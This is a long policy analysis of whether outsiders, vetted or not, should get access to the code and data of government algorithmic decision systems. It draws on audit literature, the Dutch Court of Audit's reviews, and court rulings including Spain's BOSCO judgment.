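Statistical agencies already run a system much like the one these proposals describe. They hold microdata, which are records about individual people or businesses instead of totals, and promise to keep them confidential. Researchers sometimes need the individual records, for example to follow workers from one job to the next. The U.S. Census Bureau admits these researchers to Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, many of which are at universities. Britain's Office for National Statistics has a similar Secure Research Service.

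A researcher applies for access for one project, explaining the question, the datasets and why published figures would not answer it. In Britain, an accreditation panel considers whether the project serves the public good. American law requires research on the Census Bureau's confidential data to benefit the bureau's own programs, a condition that would be far too narrow for audits.

Officials then vet the researcher. In the United States, researchers undergo a background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality, and anyone who breaks the oath can face up to five years in prison. British applicants need suitable qualifications or experience, and must take a training course and pass a test.

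Approved researchers work on the agency's computers, either in a secure room or, for some projects, over a controlled remote connection. The agency removes names and other direct identifiers, and gives researchers only the datasets their project needs. They can write and run their own analyses, but they cannot take away copies of the data.

Trained staff check every result before it leaves the system. If a table shows that only one person in a small town receives a certain benefit, and gives that person's income, neighbors might work out who it is. The checker would then have the researcher merge several towns or remove the figure. Checkers also look at earlier releases, because someone could subtract one published total from another to reveal an individual.

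The researcher can then publish the cleared results. The check is about whether they identify anyone, not whether the agency likes the conclusions.

An agency could handle the outcome data from an AI decision system in almost the same way. Source code is harder to handle, because a finding may reveal part of the secret. An auditor who reports that the housing program counts the same missed rent payment twice has disclosed how part of the code works. The rules would have to allow findings like this, while letting checkers remove personal data and long extracts of code. The checkers should also work for someone other than the housing agency, because an audit of its own program could embarrass it, whereas a statistical office has little to lose from a study of wages.

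### Who may become an auditor

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) offer the most detailed plan for a vetted system in *Outsider Oversight*. They compared 13 kinds of audit, from nursing-home inspections to safety tests on children's products, and reviewed research on what makes audits effective. They found that auditors had some access to confidential information in every system surveyed except AI, and they consider lack of access the most serious weakness in outside audits of AI.

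Raji and colleagues recommend that a professional body train and accredit auditors under common standards. Their evidence for training includes a study of food-safety inspectors who looked at the same conditions and disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomized trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. The evidence for government licensing is weaker. Several studies found that changing the licensing requirements for accountants made no meaningful difference to quality, and licensing tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work.

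The proposal includes a public oversight board, above the professional body, to monitor the auditors. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen failed to stop its client Enron from overstating profits by $1.5 billion. One study found that the accounting board's inspections improved the quality of financial audits by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

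Any accreditor might exclude an agency's critics, or admit only people who ask conventional questions. Either could leave errors undetected, as the history of facial recognition testing shows. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, regularly tested the technology but for years did not measure how accuracy differed between demographic groups. It began to do so after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

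Academics may favor questions that are new to their field over those that matter to the people affected, so Raji and colleagues would also accredit public-interest groups, law firms and journalists. Broad eligibility would help only if the accreditor judged applicants on competence, security and conflicts of interest, and had to give written reasons for rejecting them. Journalists who signed a confidentiality agreement would also need to remain free to publish facts it covered if they learned them elsewhere, as the newspapers were in *Seattle Times*.

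### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Accreditation does not make an auditor independent. Raji and colleagues warn that an audit may be little different from an internal review if the audited organization picks and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor can see. In a two-year randomized trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central pool of public money instead of by the companies they inspected. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with businesses they had audited before.

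The evidence for rotating auditors to limit that familiarity is mixed, because an auditor who stays longer also comes to understand the organization better. The case for separating the auditor's pay from the audited organization is stronger. Raji and colleagues suggest that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay. For a government system, both the fund and the choice of auditor would have to be outside the audited agency's control.

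Controlling the terms of an audit can compromise it just as paying for it can. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit of its product. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit covered the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. People who wanted to read the results had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

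Advance notice is another problem. A study of 205 hospitals in England found that patients rated them cleaner during inspection periods. A housing agency could similarly give the auditor a corrected copy of its program while still scoring claims with an older version. The auditor would need records of which version the agency used and when.

Someone also has to decide which systems to audit. Raji and colleagues propose a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, so auditors could focus on products with repeated complaints. They recognize that complaint data is skewed. Residents of low-income and minority neighborhoods, for instance, are less likely to report problems with their streets to a city hotline. The housing program might therefore draw few complaints even if it regularly flagged the wrong people.

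If a board makes all these choices, though, outsiders have no right of access and can only take part in its inspections if it hires them. A newspaper that suspected a problem with the housing scores would still have to persuade the board to investigate. A real right of access would let accredited auditors propose their own questions and bring their own funding, alongside any audits the board assigned.

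### What the public gets to read

The public cannot check a confidential audit. Raji and colleagues cite a study of inspections in which the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews in advance. Other researchers and campaign groups could not verify the firm's work because the results were confidential.

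A law can reduce this problem by requiring a public report on every confidential inspection. Raji and colleagues propose that auditors register each report in a database and make at least a summary available. They mention two precedents for partial disclosure. The accounting oversight board does not publish defects that an audit firm corrects within 12 months. The Food and Drug Administration releases a summary of a medical device's safety and effectiveness but withholds the confidential parts of the application for approval.

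Their plan would allow the summaries to be public or limited to vetted readers. Restricting the summary is hard to justify for a government system, since the people it judges would have to trust both the agency and the auditor. A public report on the housing program could state how often its flags were wrong for single parents and for couples, without revealing the threshold or anyone's records. It could also list what the auditor asked to see and what the agency refused. A second accredited auditor could then repeat the analysis.

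Public reports would also partly answer Bloch-Wehba's objection that protective orders prevent people who find a fault from warning others. A claimant's lawyer could cite the report and ask a court for the details. But publication does not always change behavior. One study found that food businesses complied better with safety rules when inspectors' results were public, while others found little effect. A study of restaurant grades found that the grades drew inspectors away from more serious hazards.

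### Refusals and lawsuits

An agency can defeat a right of access by refusing requests if nobody can overrule it. Pasquale describes a way to handle refusals that comes from advertising, where an industry body reviews complaints about misleading advertisements and recommends changes. Advertisers comply more than 95 percent of the time. If one refuses, the body can refer the dispute to the Federal Trade Commission, which has legal powers over deceptive advertising. An audit law could similarly send an agency's refusals first to the oversight board and then to a judge, who would review them as judges do under FOIA. Applicants denied accreditation would also need a way to appeal.

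Raji and colleagues deliberately leave open whether their system should rest on legislation, regulation or voluntary commitments. The choice matters most here, because if an agency turns an auditor away from a voluntary scheme, the auditor has no one to appeal to.

Auditors also need protection from lawsuits. NTIA warns that researchers may face claims for infringing copyright, breaking a contract or getting around a website's terms of service. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying how it delivered advertisements, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society groups that had scrutinized it. The Supreme Court narrowed the main federal anti-hacking law in 2021, but NTIA says this did not fully dispel researchers' fears. Many people who sent comments to the agency wanted a safe harbor, a rule that would shield research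 into AI risks from such claims.

A safe harbor can come with conditions. Raji and colleagues suggest that auditors could lose their credentials for selling information to a competitor, using the data for another purpose or failing to keep it secure. For government systems, the protection would also have to override any clause in the vendor's contract that forbids testing. The protection should not depend on accreditation alone. Journalists and academics already test some systems from the outside without permission, and a law that protected only accredited auditors could make that work look less legitimate and make it easier to challenge in court.

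## The case against a right of outside access

Some critics accept that governments must justify their use of software but reject any general right for outsiders, even vetted ones, to examine it. In their view, an agency owes reasons to the people it makes decisions about and evidence to the courts that review those decisions. Coglianese and Lehr (2019) argue in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that American agencies can meet both obligations under existing law without disclosing everything about their systems.

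### What American law already requires

Coglianese and Lehr distinguish two meanings of open government. "Fishbowl transparency" lets the public see what officials are doing, for example through open meetings and records requests. "Reasoned transparency" means an agency explains why it acted. They think machine learning creates a new difficulty only for the second, because it is hard to put into words how a machine-learning program combines its inputs. They don't see this as a legal obstacle, since courts have never demanded a complete explanation from human officials.

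They argue that an agency has to disclose fairly little. To show that a program serves a legitimate purpose, the agency can name the outcome the program predicts and the objective function, the mathematical statement of what the program is tuned to achieve. For the housing program, the outcome might be whether a claim contains a serious error, and the objective function might treat a missed error as twice as bad as a false alarm. Due process requires more when a program decides someone's case. The agency should show the person the data it holds about them, report how often the program is wrong on test cases, and disclose the results of checks on whether the program ran correctly.

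Usually, none of this requires source code. Coglianese and Lehr compare the program to a thermometer. An agency that penalizes a business for storing food at the wrong temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate and that its staff used it properly.

Judges also tend to defer to agencies on technical questions. In one case, the federal fisheries service listed the beluga whales of Alaska's Cook Inlet as endangered after using a statistical model to forecast their decline. Alaska objected that the service had picked one of 31 models without explaining why. A federal court upheld the listing in 2011, relying on the model's testing and peer review, and did not ask for the underlying data or for anyone to replicate the results. Coglianese and Lehr also cite a count of 64 Supreme Court cases since 1982 on whether an agency had acted arbitrarily, of which the agency won more than 90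 percent.

Even a successful challenge may not give the challengers access to the software. Houston's teachers argued that they could not contest their ratings without access to the vendor's algorithm. A federal judge let that claim proceed in 2017 but accepted that due process did not entitle them to the vendor's trade secrets. If the secret ratings proved unfair, the school district would have to make its decisions another way.

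Coglianese and Lehr describe what the law requires and say they take no position on how much disclosure would be good policy. They assume a responsible agency, but concede that many agencies may lack staff with the expertise to make sound design choices. Error rates measured by such an agency may be unreliable. Independent scientists, including some from Alaska's own wildlife department, had reviewed the whale model, but a benefits program may never have had such a review. Coglianese and Lehr suggest that judges could examine confidential material in private, or that peer reviewers could sign nondisclosure agreements. In practice this would be close to vetted access, except that the reviewers would have no right to it.

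### Why source code may not settle the matter

A second group of critics doubts that disclosure would give outsiders the information they want. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) call it naive to expect that publishing a system's code, inputs and outputs will show whether it treats people consistently. Even experts often struggle to predict a program's behavior from its code. In machine learning, the code shows only how the system learns, and the rule it uses to decide cases comes from the data. Some systems also change after every decision, so a released copy may not explain later decisions.

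Published code also does not prove that the agency used it, or that it ran the code only once. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a lottery program that assigns each entrant a random number and awards prizes to those with the lowest numbers. Anyone can read the program and see that it is fair, but it produces different numbers each time it runs, so a corrupt official could rerun it until a friend won without changing the code.

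They also point out that testing a finished program cannot rule out every fault. Observers can be certain that a program has a particular property only if its designers built it to guarantee that property.

Public code can also go unexamined, or experts can examine it and miss the problem. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software that protected hundreds of thousands of web servers. The code was public and many skilled programmers worked with it, but the flaw went unnoticed from 2011 to 2014. Deven Desai and Joshua Kroll, quoted by Bloch-Wehba, write in *Trust but Verify* (2017) that handing over code often won't produce the political accountability that supporters of transparency want.

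Kroll and colleagues would instead design systems to produce proof of their own compliance, mainly using two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a string of characters that the agency computes from its secret rule and publishes. The string reveals nothing about the rule, but a different rule would not match it. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that a statement is true without learning the secret behind it.

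Before scoring any claims, the housing agency could publish a commitment to its scoring rule. For each claim, it would then publish commitments to the claimant's data and the score, along with a proof that the committed rule produces that score from that data. A claimant with a score of 74 could then verify that the agency had used the same rule for everyone, without seeing the rule or anyone else's records. In a dispute, the agency could show a judge what it had committed to. Similar methods can show that a rule ignores a particular fact, such as race, or that nobody rigged a random choice.

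These proofs have a narrower scope than most audits. They guarantee what Kroll and colleagues call "procedural regularity," and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a consistently applied rule can still be bad policy. The housing program would pass even if it counted every missed rent payment twice. The tools also work best when designers include them from the start, so they help little with systems already in use. For private operators that don't adopt them, Kroll and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require disclosure of code and inputs, at least to courts. It would be hard to justify requiring less of a public agency that had no such proofs.

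### Who uses transparency laws, and who pays

In *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (2018), the legal scholar David Pozen criticizes the "transparency entitlement," the right of people with no stake in a decision to demand the government's records about it. Bloch-Wehba summarizes two of the complaints about this feature of American law. One is that it puts heavy burdens on agencies, which Pozen thinks can threaten the "capacity and legitimacy" of public institutions. The other is that it lets companies profit by collecting and reselling government records. Margaret Kwoka's *FOIA, Inc.* (2016) studied commercial requesters and concluded that most of their uses of the law fall outside its purpose.

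A similar pattern could develop with AI systems. A rival vendor might request the housing program's specifications to prepare its own bid, and agency staff would take weeks to decide what to black out while a newspaper's request waited in the same queue. But the evidence concerns records requests in general, and agencies might get far fewer about software. The objection also applies mainly to a right open to everyone. A vetted scheme could refuse applicants who wanted the material for commercial use, although vetting would also create administrative work.

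### Whether people would game an open system

The usual practical objection is that people would game the system, which Kroll and colleagues illustrate with tax audits. A tax agency looks for signs that earlier audits linked to evasion. If it published those signs, evaders would avoid them, and the signs would stop being useful. People have a reason to do this whenever they gain more from a better score than they lose by changing a fact about themselves.

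This argument from incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show how often disclosure has led to cheating. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think the danger arises only in limited circumstances. They count behavior as gaming only if it is socially undesirable and gets people results they don't deserve, so a claimant who learns the rules and corrects a mistake that would have led to an unjustified refusal is not gaming. They also cite research suggesting that publishing a machine-learning model can make its predictions more accurate, even when gaming takes little effort.

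Cofone and Strandburg worry mainly that the people who run a system are supposed to serve the public but may have interests of their own. An agency might sincerely fear gaming, or it might use that fear to hide a poor design. They would therefore treat the agency's claim about gaming as open to challenge, and use the pattern of a system's errors to decide when to require more disclosure. In the housing example, the gap in wrong flags between single parents and couples would create a presumption in favor of disclosure, which the agency could try to rebut. They would also vary what each audience sees, for instance by publishing error rates but showing the code only to regulators.

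Agencies can also make gaming harder without secrecy. Kroll and colleagues note that if a tax agency picks some returns at random, evaders can lower their risk of an audit but never eliminate it. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) recommends random sampling to reduce the risks of systems that profile people. Random checks would also reveal bad claims that the housing score misses.

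### Security, privacy and vendors

The security objection is that published code helps attackers. Spain's government made this argument about a program that checks who qualifies for discounted electricity. Heartbleed offers some support for it, because anyone who found that flaw before 2014 could have exploited it instead of reporting it. But Heartbleed also shows that a system's own maintainers can miss a serious flaw, which is a reason to let more people look. A vetted auditor working on the agency's own computers also poses much less risk than publication.

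The privacy objection has firmer support. Coglianese and Lehr point to federal laws protecting medical, educational, credit and census records that a program might use. Kroll and colleagues add that a result can itself be sensitive, for example by revealing that the tax agency audited someone. They cite research showing that a few facts, such as postal code, gender and birth month, can identify a person. This is a strong reason not to publish claim records or training data, but a scoring rule seldom contains personal information.

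The weakest of these objections is that vendors would stop bidding for government work. New (2018), in *How (and how not) to fix AI*, argues that forcing companies to disclose source code "would cause more harm than good," because it regulates their business models when governments should hold operators accountable for outcomes. This is a prediction about incentives, and a fall in bids after an agency began requiring disclosure would be better evidence. Vendors that sell mainly to governments also have few other customers to turn to. Coglianese and Lehr expect that agencies can settle most conflicts by specifying in their contracts what must stay confidential. Holding operators accountable for outcomes also requires someone to see those outcomes, so New's argument counts much more against disclosing code than against releasing outcome data.

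### The privacy of a judge's deliberations

Critics can also draw on the comparison with courts. In an open court, the public can see the evidence, the arguments and the judge's reasons, but not the judge's drafts, the judge's conversations with law clerks or the jury's deliberations. An auditor who asks for source code or model weights is asking to see the decision-maker's internal workings, which open courts do not show the public.

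American law treats officials in much the same way. The Supreme Court said in 1938 that judges should not probe an official's mental processes, and courts ordinarily look only at the reasons the agency gives. Coglianese and Lehr infer that if courts can do without seeing into administrators' minds, they can also do without seeing inside a program. Stapp's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?* (2018) quotes an investor who calls human intelligence a black box too.

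Judges, however, publish their reasons, and the losing side can usually appeal. Many AI decision systems offer neither reasons nor an appeal. A claimant flagged by the housing program may know only that a payment is late, and there may be no formal decision to appeal. Under American law, agencies generally don't have to explain how they choose whom to investigate. Coglianese and Lehr also expect the exemption for law-enforcement records to cover the methods behind such choices. The safeguards that make private deliberation acceptable in court are therefore often missing for systems that score people for investigation.

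Private deliberation also lets judges and jurors test an idea or change their minds without embarrassment, a reason for secrecy that doesn't apply to a program in daily use. The program's scoring rule, applied to thousands of people, is more like a regulation than a judge's private thoughts. The objection has some force when an agency gives full reasons, publishes error rates and allows appeals, since an auditor might then have little need for inside access. It has almost no force against releasing outcome data, which resemble a court's published record of who won and who lost.

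### Official auditors as an alternative

Critics can also point to public audit offices, which have legal powers to examine government and already handle confidential material. The Netherlands Court of Audit, an audit office rather than a law court, has examined government algorithms. Its first study, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), called for better scrutiny and quality control of complex systems. The office reported that ministries had supplied all the information it requested.

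The office then examined individual systems using a new audit framework, which it had drawn up in consultation with public bodies because the government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms. The full Dutch report by the Algemene Rekenkamer (the office's Dutch name) groups the tests under five headings: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT management, and ethics.

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit chose nine algorithms then in use. It looked for systems with large effects on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use, and included both simple and complex programs from different areas of government.

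Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The office's announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), lists them as one that decides whether people are medically fit to drive, one that matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations, and one that checks benefit payments.

The failures were often basic. The police used a program to forecast where and when crime was likely, but did not check it for bias. The agency responsible for identity data could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photo quality correctly, which could lead to discrimination. That agency and the migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organizations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so keeping outsiders away would do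 little for their security.

The audit supports the critics' claim that officials can find serious problems without a public right of access, but it also shows the limits of relying on officials. The minister responsible for digital government promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings, but the audit office found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying." The office could only urge the responsible minister to press the two agencies. The auditors also warned that switching a system off has drawbacks. When the Dutch social insurance agency stopped using one algorithm, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

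Audits also reach only some of the systems in use. Irrgang (2021), the audit office's vice-president, said in a November speech that ministries had listed 86 algorithms, about a third of which made automated decisions. The office examined nine in 2022. By October 2024, it had counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5 percent were in the official register of algorithms. An outside auditor who relied on that register would not know about most of the systems.

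Auditors pay even less attention to local government. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report* found that only a few local audit bodies in the Netherlands studied AI systems, and only sporadically. One of them, in Rotterdam, warned in 2021 that the city's model for predicting welfare fraud might be using gender and neighborhood. According to Compact, a member of parliament then asked about local governments' algorithms, and the interior minister declined to order a national investigation, partly because municipalities were responsible for investigating their own systems. In a town without an active audit office, residents who suspected the same problem would have had no official auditor to turn to.

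## How courts have ruled on requests to open an algorithm

Supporters of public access argue that the reasons for opening courtrooms also apply to software that makes decisions about people. Two groups of rulings test that argument. In the first, American courts considered whether the constitutional right of access covers government agency hearings. In the second, courts in the United States and Europe ruled on demands to see or challenge an algorithm.

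### Hearings outside the courts

Immigration judges in the United States work for the Justice Department, so a deportation hearing is an administrative proceeding. Ten days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, the chief immigration judge closed all hearings the government considered of "special interest" to its terrorism investigation. Newspapers challenged the order, and two federal appeals courts disagreed about it.

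In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), the appeals court in Cincinnati applied the *Press-Enterprise* "experience and logic" test and ruled for the press. It found that deportation hearings had usually been open and that they work much like trials. The government could still ask to close a particular hearing, but it had to justify each closure.

About six weeks later, in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* (2002), the appeals court in Philadelphia applied the same test and upheld the same order by two votes to one. The majority thought the history of open deportation hearings was too short and patchy to create a constitutional right. It also read the logic half of the test differently, weighing the harm openness might do as well as the good. The government had argued that terrorists could piece together the investigation from small details disclosed at many hearings, and the majority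 deferred to that judgment. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the disagreement remains.

An auditor would struggle to get access under the Philadelphia court's approach. Decision software has almost no history of openness, and an agency could argue that disclosure could lead to gaming or hacking.

*NYCLU v. New York City Transit Authority* (2012) offers an argument for public access to a process too new to have a long history of openness. The transit authority ran its own tribunal for people accused of breaking subway and bus rules, and it excluded observers if the accused person objected. The New York Civil Liberties Union wanted to attend, and the federal appeals court in New York held that the public had a First Amendment right to do so, although the tribunal was only a few decades old. The judges looked at the tribunal's function, which was to hear the same kinds of charges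 that criminal courts had long heard in public, and held that the government could not avoid the right of access by moving that work to a new body.

This reasoning could support public access to some automated decisions. If a city replaced its traffic court with software that set fines, a newspaper could argue that the public had always been able to watch those decisions. The same goes for building permits that a planning board used to decide at public meetings. The argument is much weaker for benefits claims, because caseworkers have traditionally decided them in private, using confidential files.

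All three rulings also concerned hearings that people could attend. The housing program scores a claim before any hearing, and often no hearing follows. A right to attend would not give an outsider access to the scoring rule, so a court would have to extend these precedents considerably to cover the software.

### Three American cases about algorithms

*United States v. Johnson* was a federal gun case in New York. The evidence against Kevin Johnson included DNA results from the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program the city medical examiner's office had written to analyze mixed samples. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the office to give the source code to the defense under a protective order. The following year ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, asked her to lift the protective order. She lifted it in October 2017, and ProPublica published the code online within days.

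Because ProPublica had no part in the prosecution, this is the closest American example of an outsider obtaining an algorithm through access to court records. But ProPublica's access depended on the defense having obtained the code first. If Johnson had pleaded guilty earlier, the case would have contained no copy for ProPublica to request. It also helped that a public agency had written the program, so no vendor was defending a product it sold. Many similar disputes have ended with the protective order still in force.

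In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities wanted to know why Idaho's formula had reduced their Medicaid budgets. The state called the formula a trade secret, and the claimants refused to view it under the state's confidentiality terms. The federal court made Idaho disclose it to them. In 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula violated due process because it was based on unreliable data and produced arbitrary results, and he required the state to test its budget tool regularly.

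Only the claimants, their lawyers and their experts got to examine Idaho's formula. The public learned about its faults from the judge's opinion. Due process gave the claimants a strong right because the state was reducing benefits they already received, but a researcher with no benefits at stake could not have brought the same claim.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows that even someone directly affected by an algorithm can lose a challenge to its secrecy. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge who sentenced him to prison had seen his risk scores from a commercial program called COMPAS. Loomis asked for a new sentence, arguing that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company that made the program kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court refused, reasoning that he could check the answers about himself that went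 into the program, that he had seen the same scores as the judge, and that the scores had not determined the sentence.

The court did require future sentencing reports containing these scores to carry written warnings, including one that the company's secrecy prevents anyone from knowing how the program weighs each factor. Neither Loomis nor the public got to see the method. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

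Loomis had not asked for the code on the public's behalf, so the ruling does not settle whether the First Amendment gives the public a right to see it. But the ruling makes such a claim harder in practice, because a newspaper will have trouble showing that the public needs the method if a court thinks the person being sentenced can manage without it.

### BOSCO from the first request to the Supreme Court

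The most detailed judgment on an outsider's request for access to a government computer program is the Spanish Supreme Court's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, issued on September 11, 2025. It concerns BOSCO, a program that has checked applications for discounted electricity since 2017. Vulnerable households get 35 percent off part of their bill, and severely vulnerable households get 50 percent off. Eligibility depends mostly on income and household size, with higher income limits for people such as single parents and victims of gender violence. Some groups, including large families, qualify regardless of income.

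A household applies to its electricity supplier, which enters the applicant's details into BOSCO. The program checks them against government databases, such as tax and social security records, and reports whether the applicant qualifies. The supplier has to follow the result. BOSCO gives no reasons when an applicant does not qualify, partly so that the supplier doesn't see the applicant's private data. In 2024 Spain's data protection agency classified this as an automated decision, rejecting the idea that BOSCO was only a lookup tool.

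In September 2018, Civio, a Spanish nonprofit that investigates public institutions, requested BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code, and anything else that would explain how it worked. The energy ministry did not reply, which counted as a refusal under Spanish law. Civio then complained to the Transparency Council, which reviews such refusals. The ministry told the council that disclosure would endanger security and personal data and harm the state's intellectual property, and that source code was not "public information".

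In February 2019, the council ordered the ministry to release everything Civio had requested except the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property law. It dismissed the ministry's security argument because the ministry had barely explained it. The ministry handed over two documents. One described what the program did and how, and the other listed typical applicants and the result BOSCO should give for each.

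Civio found errors in BOSCO without having its code. According to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio revealed in 2019 that these errors were keeping eligible people from getting the discount. It later told the Supreme Court that the program had refused widows and had asked large families for a form of consent the rules did not require. Access to documents was enough to raise specific doubts, but Civio wanted the code to check for more errors.

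In December 2021, a Madrid judge rejected both Civio's request and its claims about errors. The judge reasoned that the two documents showed how BOSCO worked and that it worked correctly. The judge added that when the program could not complete a check, officials asked the applicant for more papers, so an incomplete check did not count as a refusal. The rules that the Tribunal Supremo later quoted suggest otherwise, because they require the supplier to reject an application if BOSCO cannot complete the check. No court has established how many people the errors affected.

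The 2021 ruling also revived the security argument. A ministry official had testified that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach the connected databases, which record whether an applicant is disabled or a victim of gender violence. The National Court agreed in April 2024. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) points out that the report the court accepted listed, among other dangers, intruders using the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

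The Supreme Court agreed in November 2024 to hear an appeal. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) accused the government of using intellectual property "as an excuse." By then the Transparency Council had changed its position on algorithms in other cases, and it withdrew from this one, leaving only the government's lawyers to defend the refusal.

### How the Spanish judges weighed the interests

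Civio lost on some points. The judges rejected its argument that BOSCO was in effect a legal rule written in computer language, and so had no copyright under Spanish law. They held that BOSCO was a computer program and that the state owned the copyright in its code. They also let the government rely on security arguments that the Transparency Council had not accepted.

Under Spain's transparency law, an exemption does not automatically defeat a request. A refusal must be justified and proportionate in the particular case, and the authority must consider whether a greater public or private interest supports access. The judges added that courts should read the exemptions narrowly because the legislature defined the right of access broadly. This resembles the American presumption of access.

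The judges saw several grounds for access. BOSCO decides whether people at risk of energy poverty get help, and rejected applicants receive no explanation. Because the program is automatic, one mistake in it can affect many applicants. Spain also had no independent authority checking that such programs worked properly, so anyone who wanted to scrutinize them outside a lawsuit needed access to the algorithm or its code. The judges concluded that a description of how BOSCO was supposed to work was not enough, since only the code would show whether the program followed the law in detail.

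The judges gave copyright little weight against the case for access. They reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their costs, and that these purposes matter much less when a public body writes a program to carry out its own duties. The mere risk of someone exploiting the code without permission could not justify refusing access.

On security, the Supreme Court could not reopen the lower courts' findings of fact, so it accepted that disclosure increased the risk of an attack. However, the government's own cybersecurity experts had said that releasing source code makes the weaknesses of any application more serious. The judges reasoned that if this were enough to refuse a request, nobody could ever obtain source code, and the law contains no such blanket exception. The lower courts had described the risk without weighing it against the public interest.

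The judges also thought that outside scrutiny could improve security by revealing flaws early and giving the government a reason to write safer code. They noted that Spain had published the code of its contact-tracing app, Radar COVID. BOSCO's code contains no applicants' data, so the rules on disclosing personal data did not apply directly.

This reasoning is persuasive for BOSCO but may not extend to every system. Published law already sets out the conditions for the discount, so releasing the code would give dishonest applicants little new information. A fraud-detection program is different, and Spanish law has an exemption for inspection and control work. The lower courts had cited that exemption for BOSCO, but the Supreme Court set it aside because those courts had not explained why it applied. A tax agency could probably give a much better explanation for its own program. Copyright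 would also weigh more heavily if a private vendor owned the program and sold it to other customers.

### Whether the access is open or conditional

The judgment gives Civio a right to the code and orders the state to provide it. The order sets no conditions, such as requiring Civio to keep the code secret, work in a secure room or show any qualifications.

The judges' reasoning is more cautious than their order. In discussing copyright, they say the state could easily reduce the risk of misuse by attaching safeguards. They suggest banning Civio from distributing the code or using it for other purposes without permission, warning it that it could be liable for breaking the ban, having it sign a promise of limited use, or imposing a duty of confidentiality. The judges used these examples to show that the risk to copyright was manageable, but did not include any of them in the order.

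That leaves room for different readings. *COMENTARIO TRANSPARENCIA ALGORITIMCA* (2025) introduces the case by asking whether the law permits opacity by default or requires government to guarantee absolute transparency of source code. Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, presents the ruling as consolidating algorithmic transparency. The judgment requires less than absolute transparency. It says that automated decisions "may" call for access to source code, and its order names one foundation and one program. It also says Civio should have the code so that it can learn how BOSCO decides and check that the program follows the law.

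The order is best read as granting unconditional access, but a future authority could cite the judges' own examples to defend reasonable conditions. The ministry would find it harder to add conditions now, because it lost the case and the final order contains none. The judgment also does not require the ministry to publish the code. Anyone else who wanted it would have to make a new request, but could cite this case as a strong precedent.

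The ruling also falls between open and vetted access. When weighing the interests involved, the judges counted Civio's role as a social watchdog in its favor, drawing on European human rights case law that protects journalists, campaign groups and researchers who seek information of public interest. But Civio did not have to be accredited, and the judges stressed that Spanish law is broader and lets anyone make a request without giving a reason.

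### What has happened since the judgment

Civio still does not have the code. It was waiting for it at the end of 2025, according to its management report for that year, which lists enforcing the ruling among the goals for 2026. At the beginning of December 2026, Civio's *Te van a deber muchas explicaciones* said that the order remained unfulfilled after more than a year. That page is an appeal for new members, so Civio has a reason to emphasize the failure, but as the intended recipient it would also know whether the code had arrived.

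The Supreme Court's order set no deadline for handing over the code, but Spanish procedural law lets the winning party ask a court to enforce a judgment if the administration has not complied within two months. More than eight years after the first request, Civio has learned everything it knows about BOSCO without the code, and Spanish authorities continue to refuse access to other systems.

### France and Italy

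Access laws in France and Italy show how much depends on how a legislature defines the right of access. Since 2016, French law has expressly treated source code as an administrative document, which people can generally request. When France introduced Parcoursup, its national university admissions platform, in 2018, it published the platform's code. But universities could use their own algorithms to help rank applicants, and a student union asked the University of the Antilles for its algorithm and code.

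A court in Guadeloupe ordered the university to disclose its admissions algorithms in February 2019, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed that decision in June, so the union did not get the code. The law that created Parcoursup let applicants ask how the university had assessed their own applications. The Conseil d'État held that this rule replaced the general right of access, so only applicants could request such information. In 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld the law on the condition that universities publish, after each admissions round, the criteria they used and how far they relied on algorithms.

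The Italian cases concern a program that assigned teachers to schools after a 2015 reform. Some teachers were sent to distant provinces and said that lower-ranked colleagues had received better places. A teachers' union asked the education ministry for the source code, but the ministry supplied only a description of the algorithm. In 2017 an administrative court in Rome ordered the ministry to release the code, reasoning that the program was an administrative document and that the union could not verify the description without the code. The Spanish judges reached much the same conclusion in 2025.

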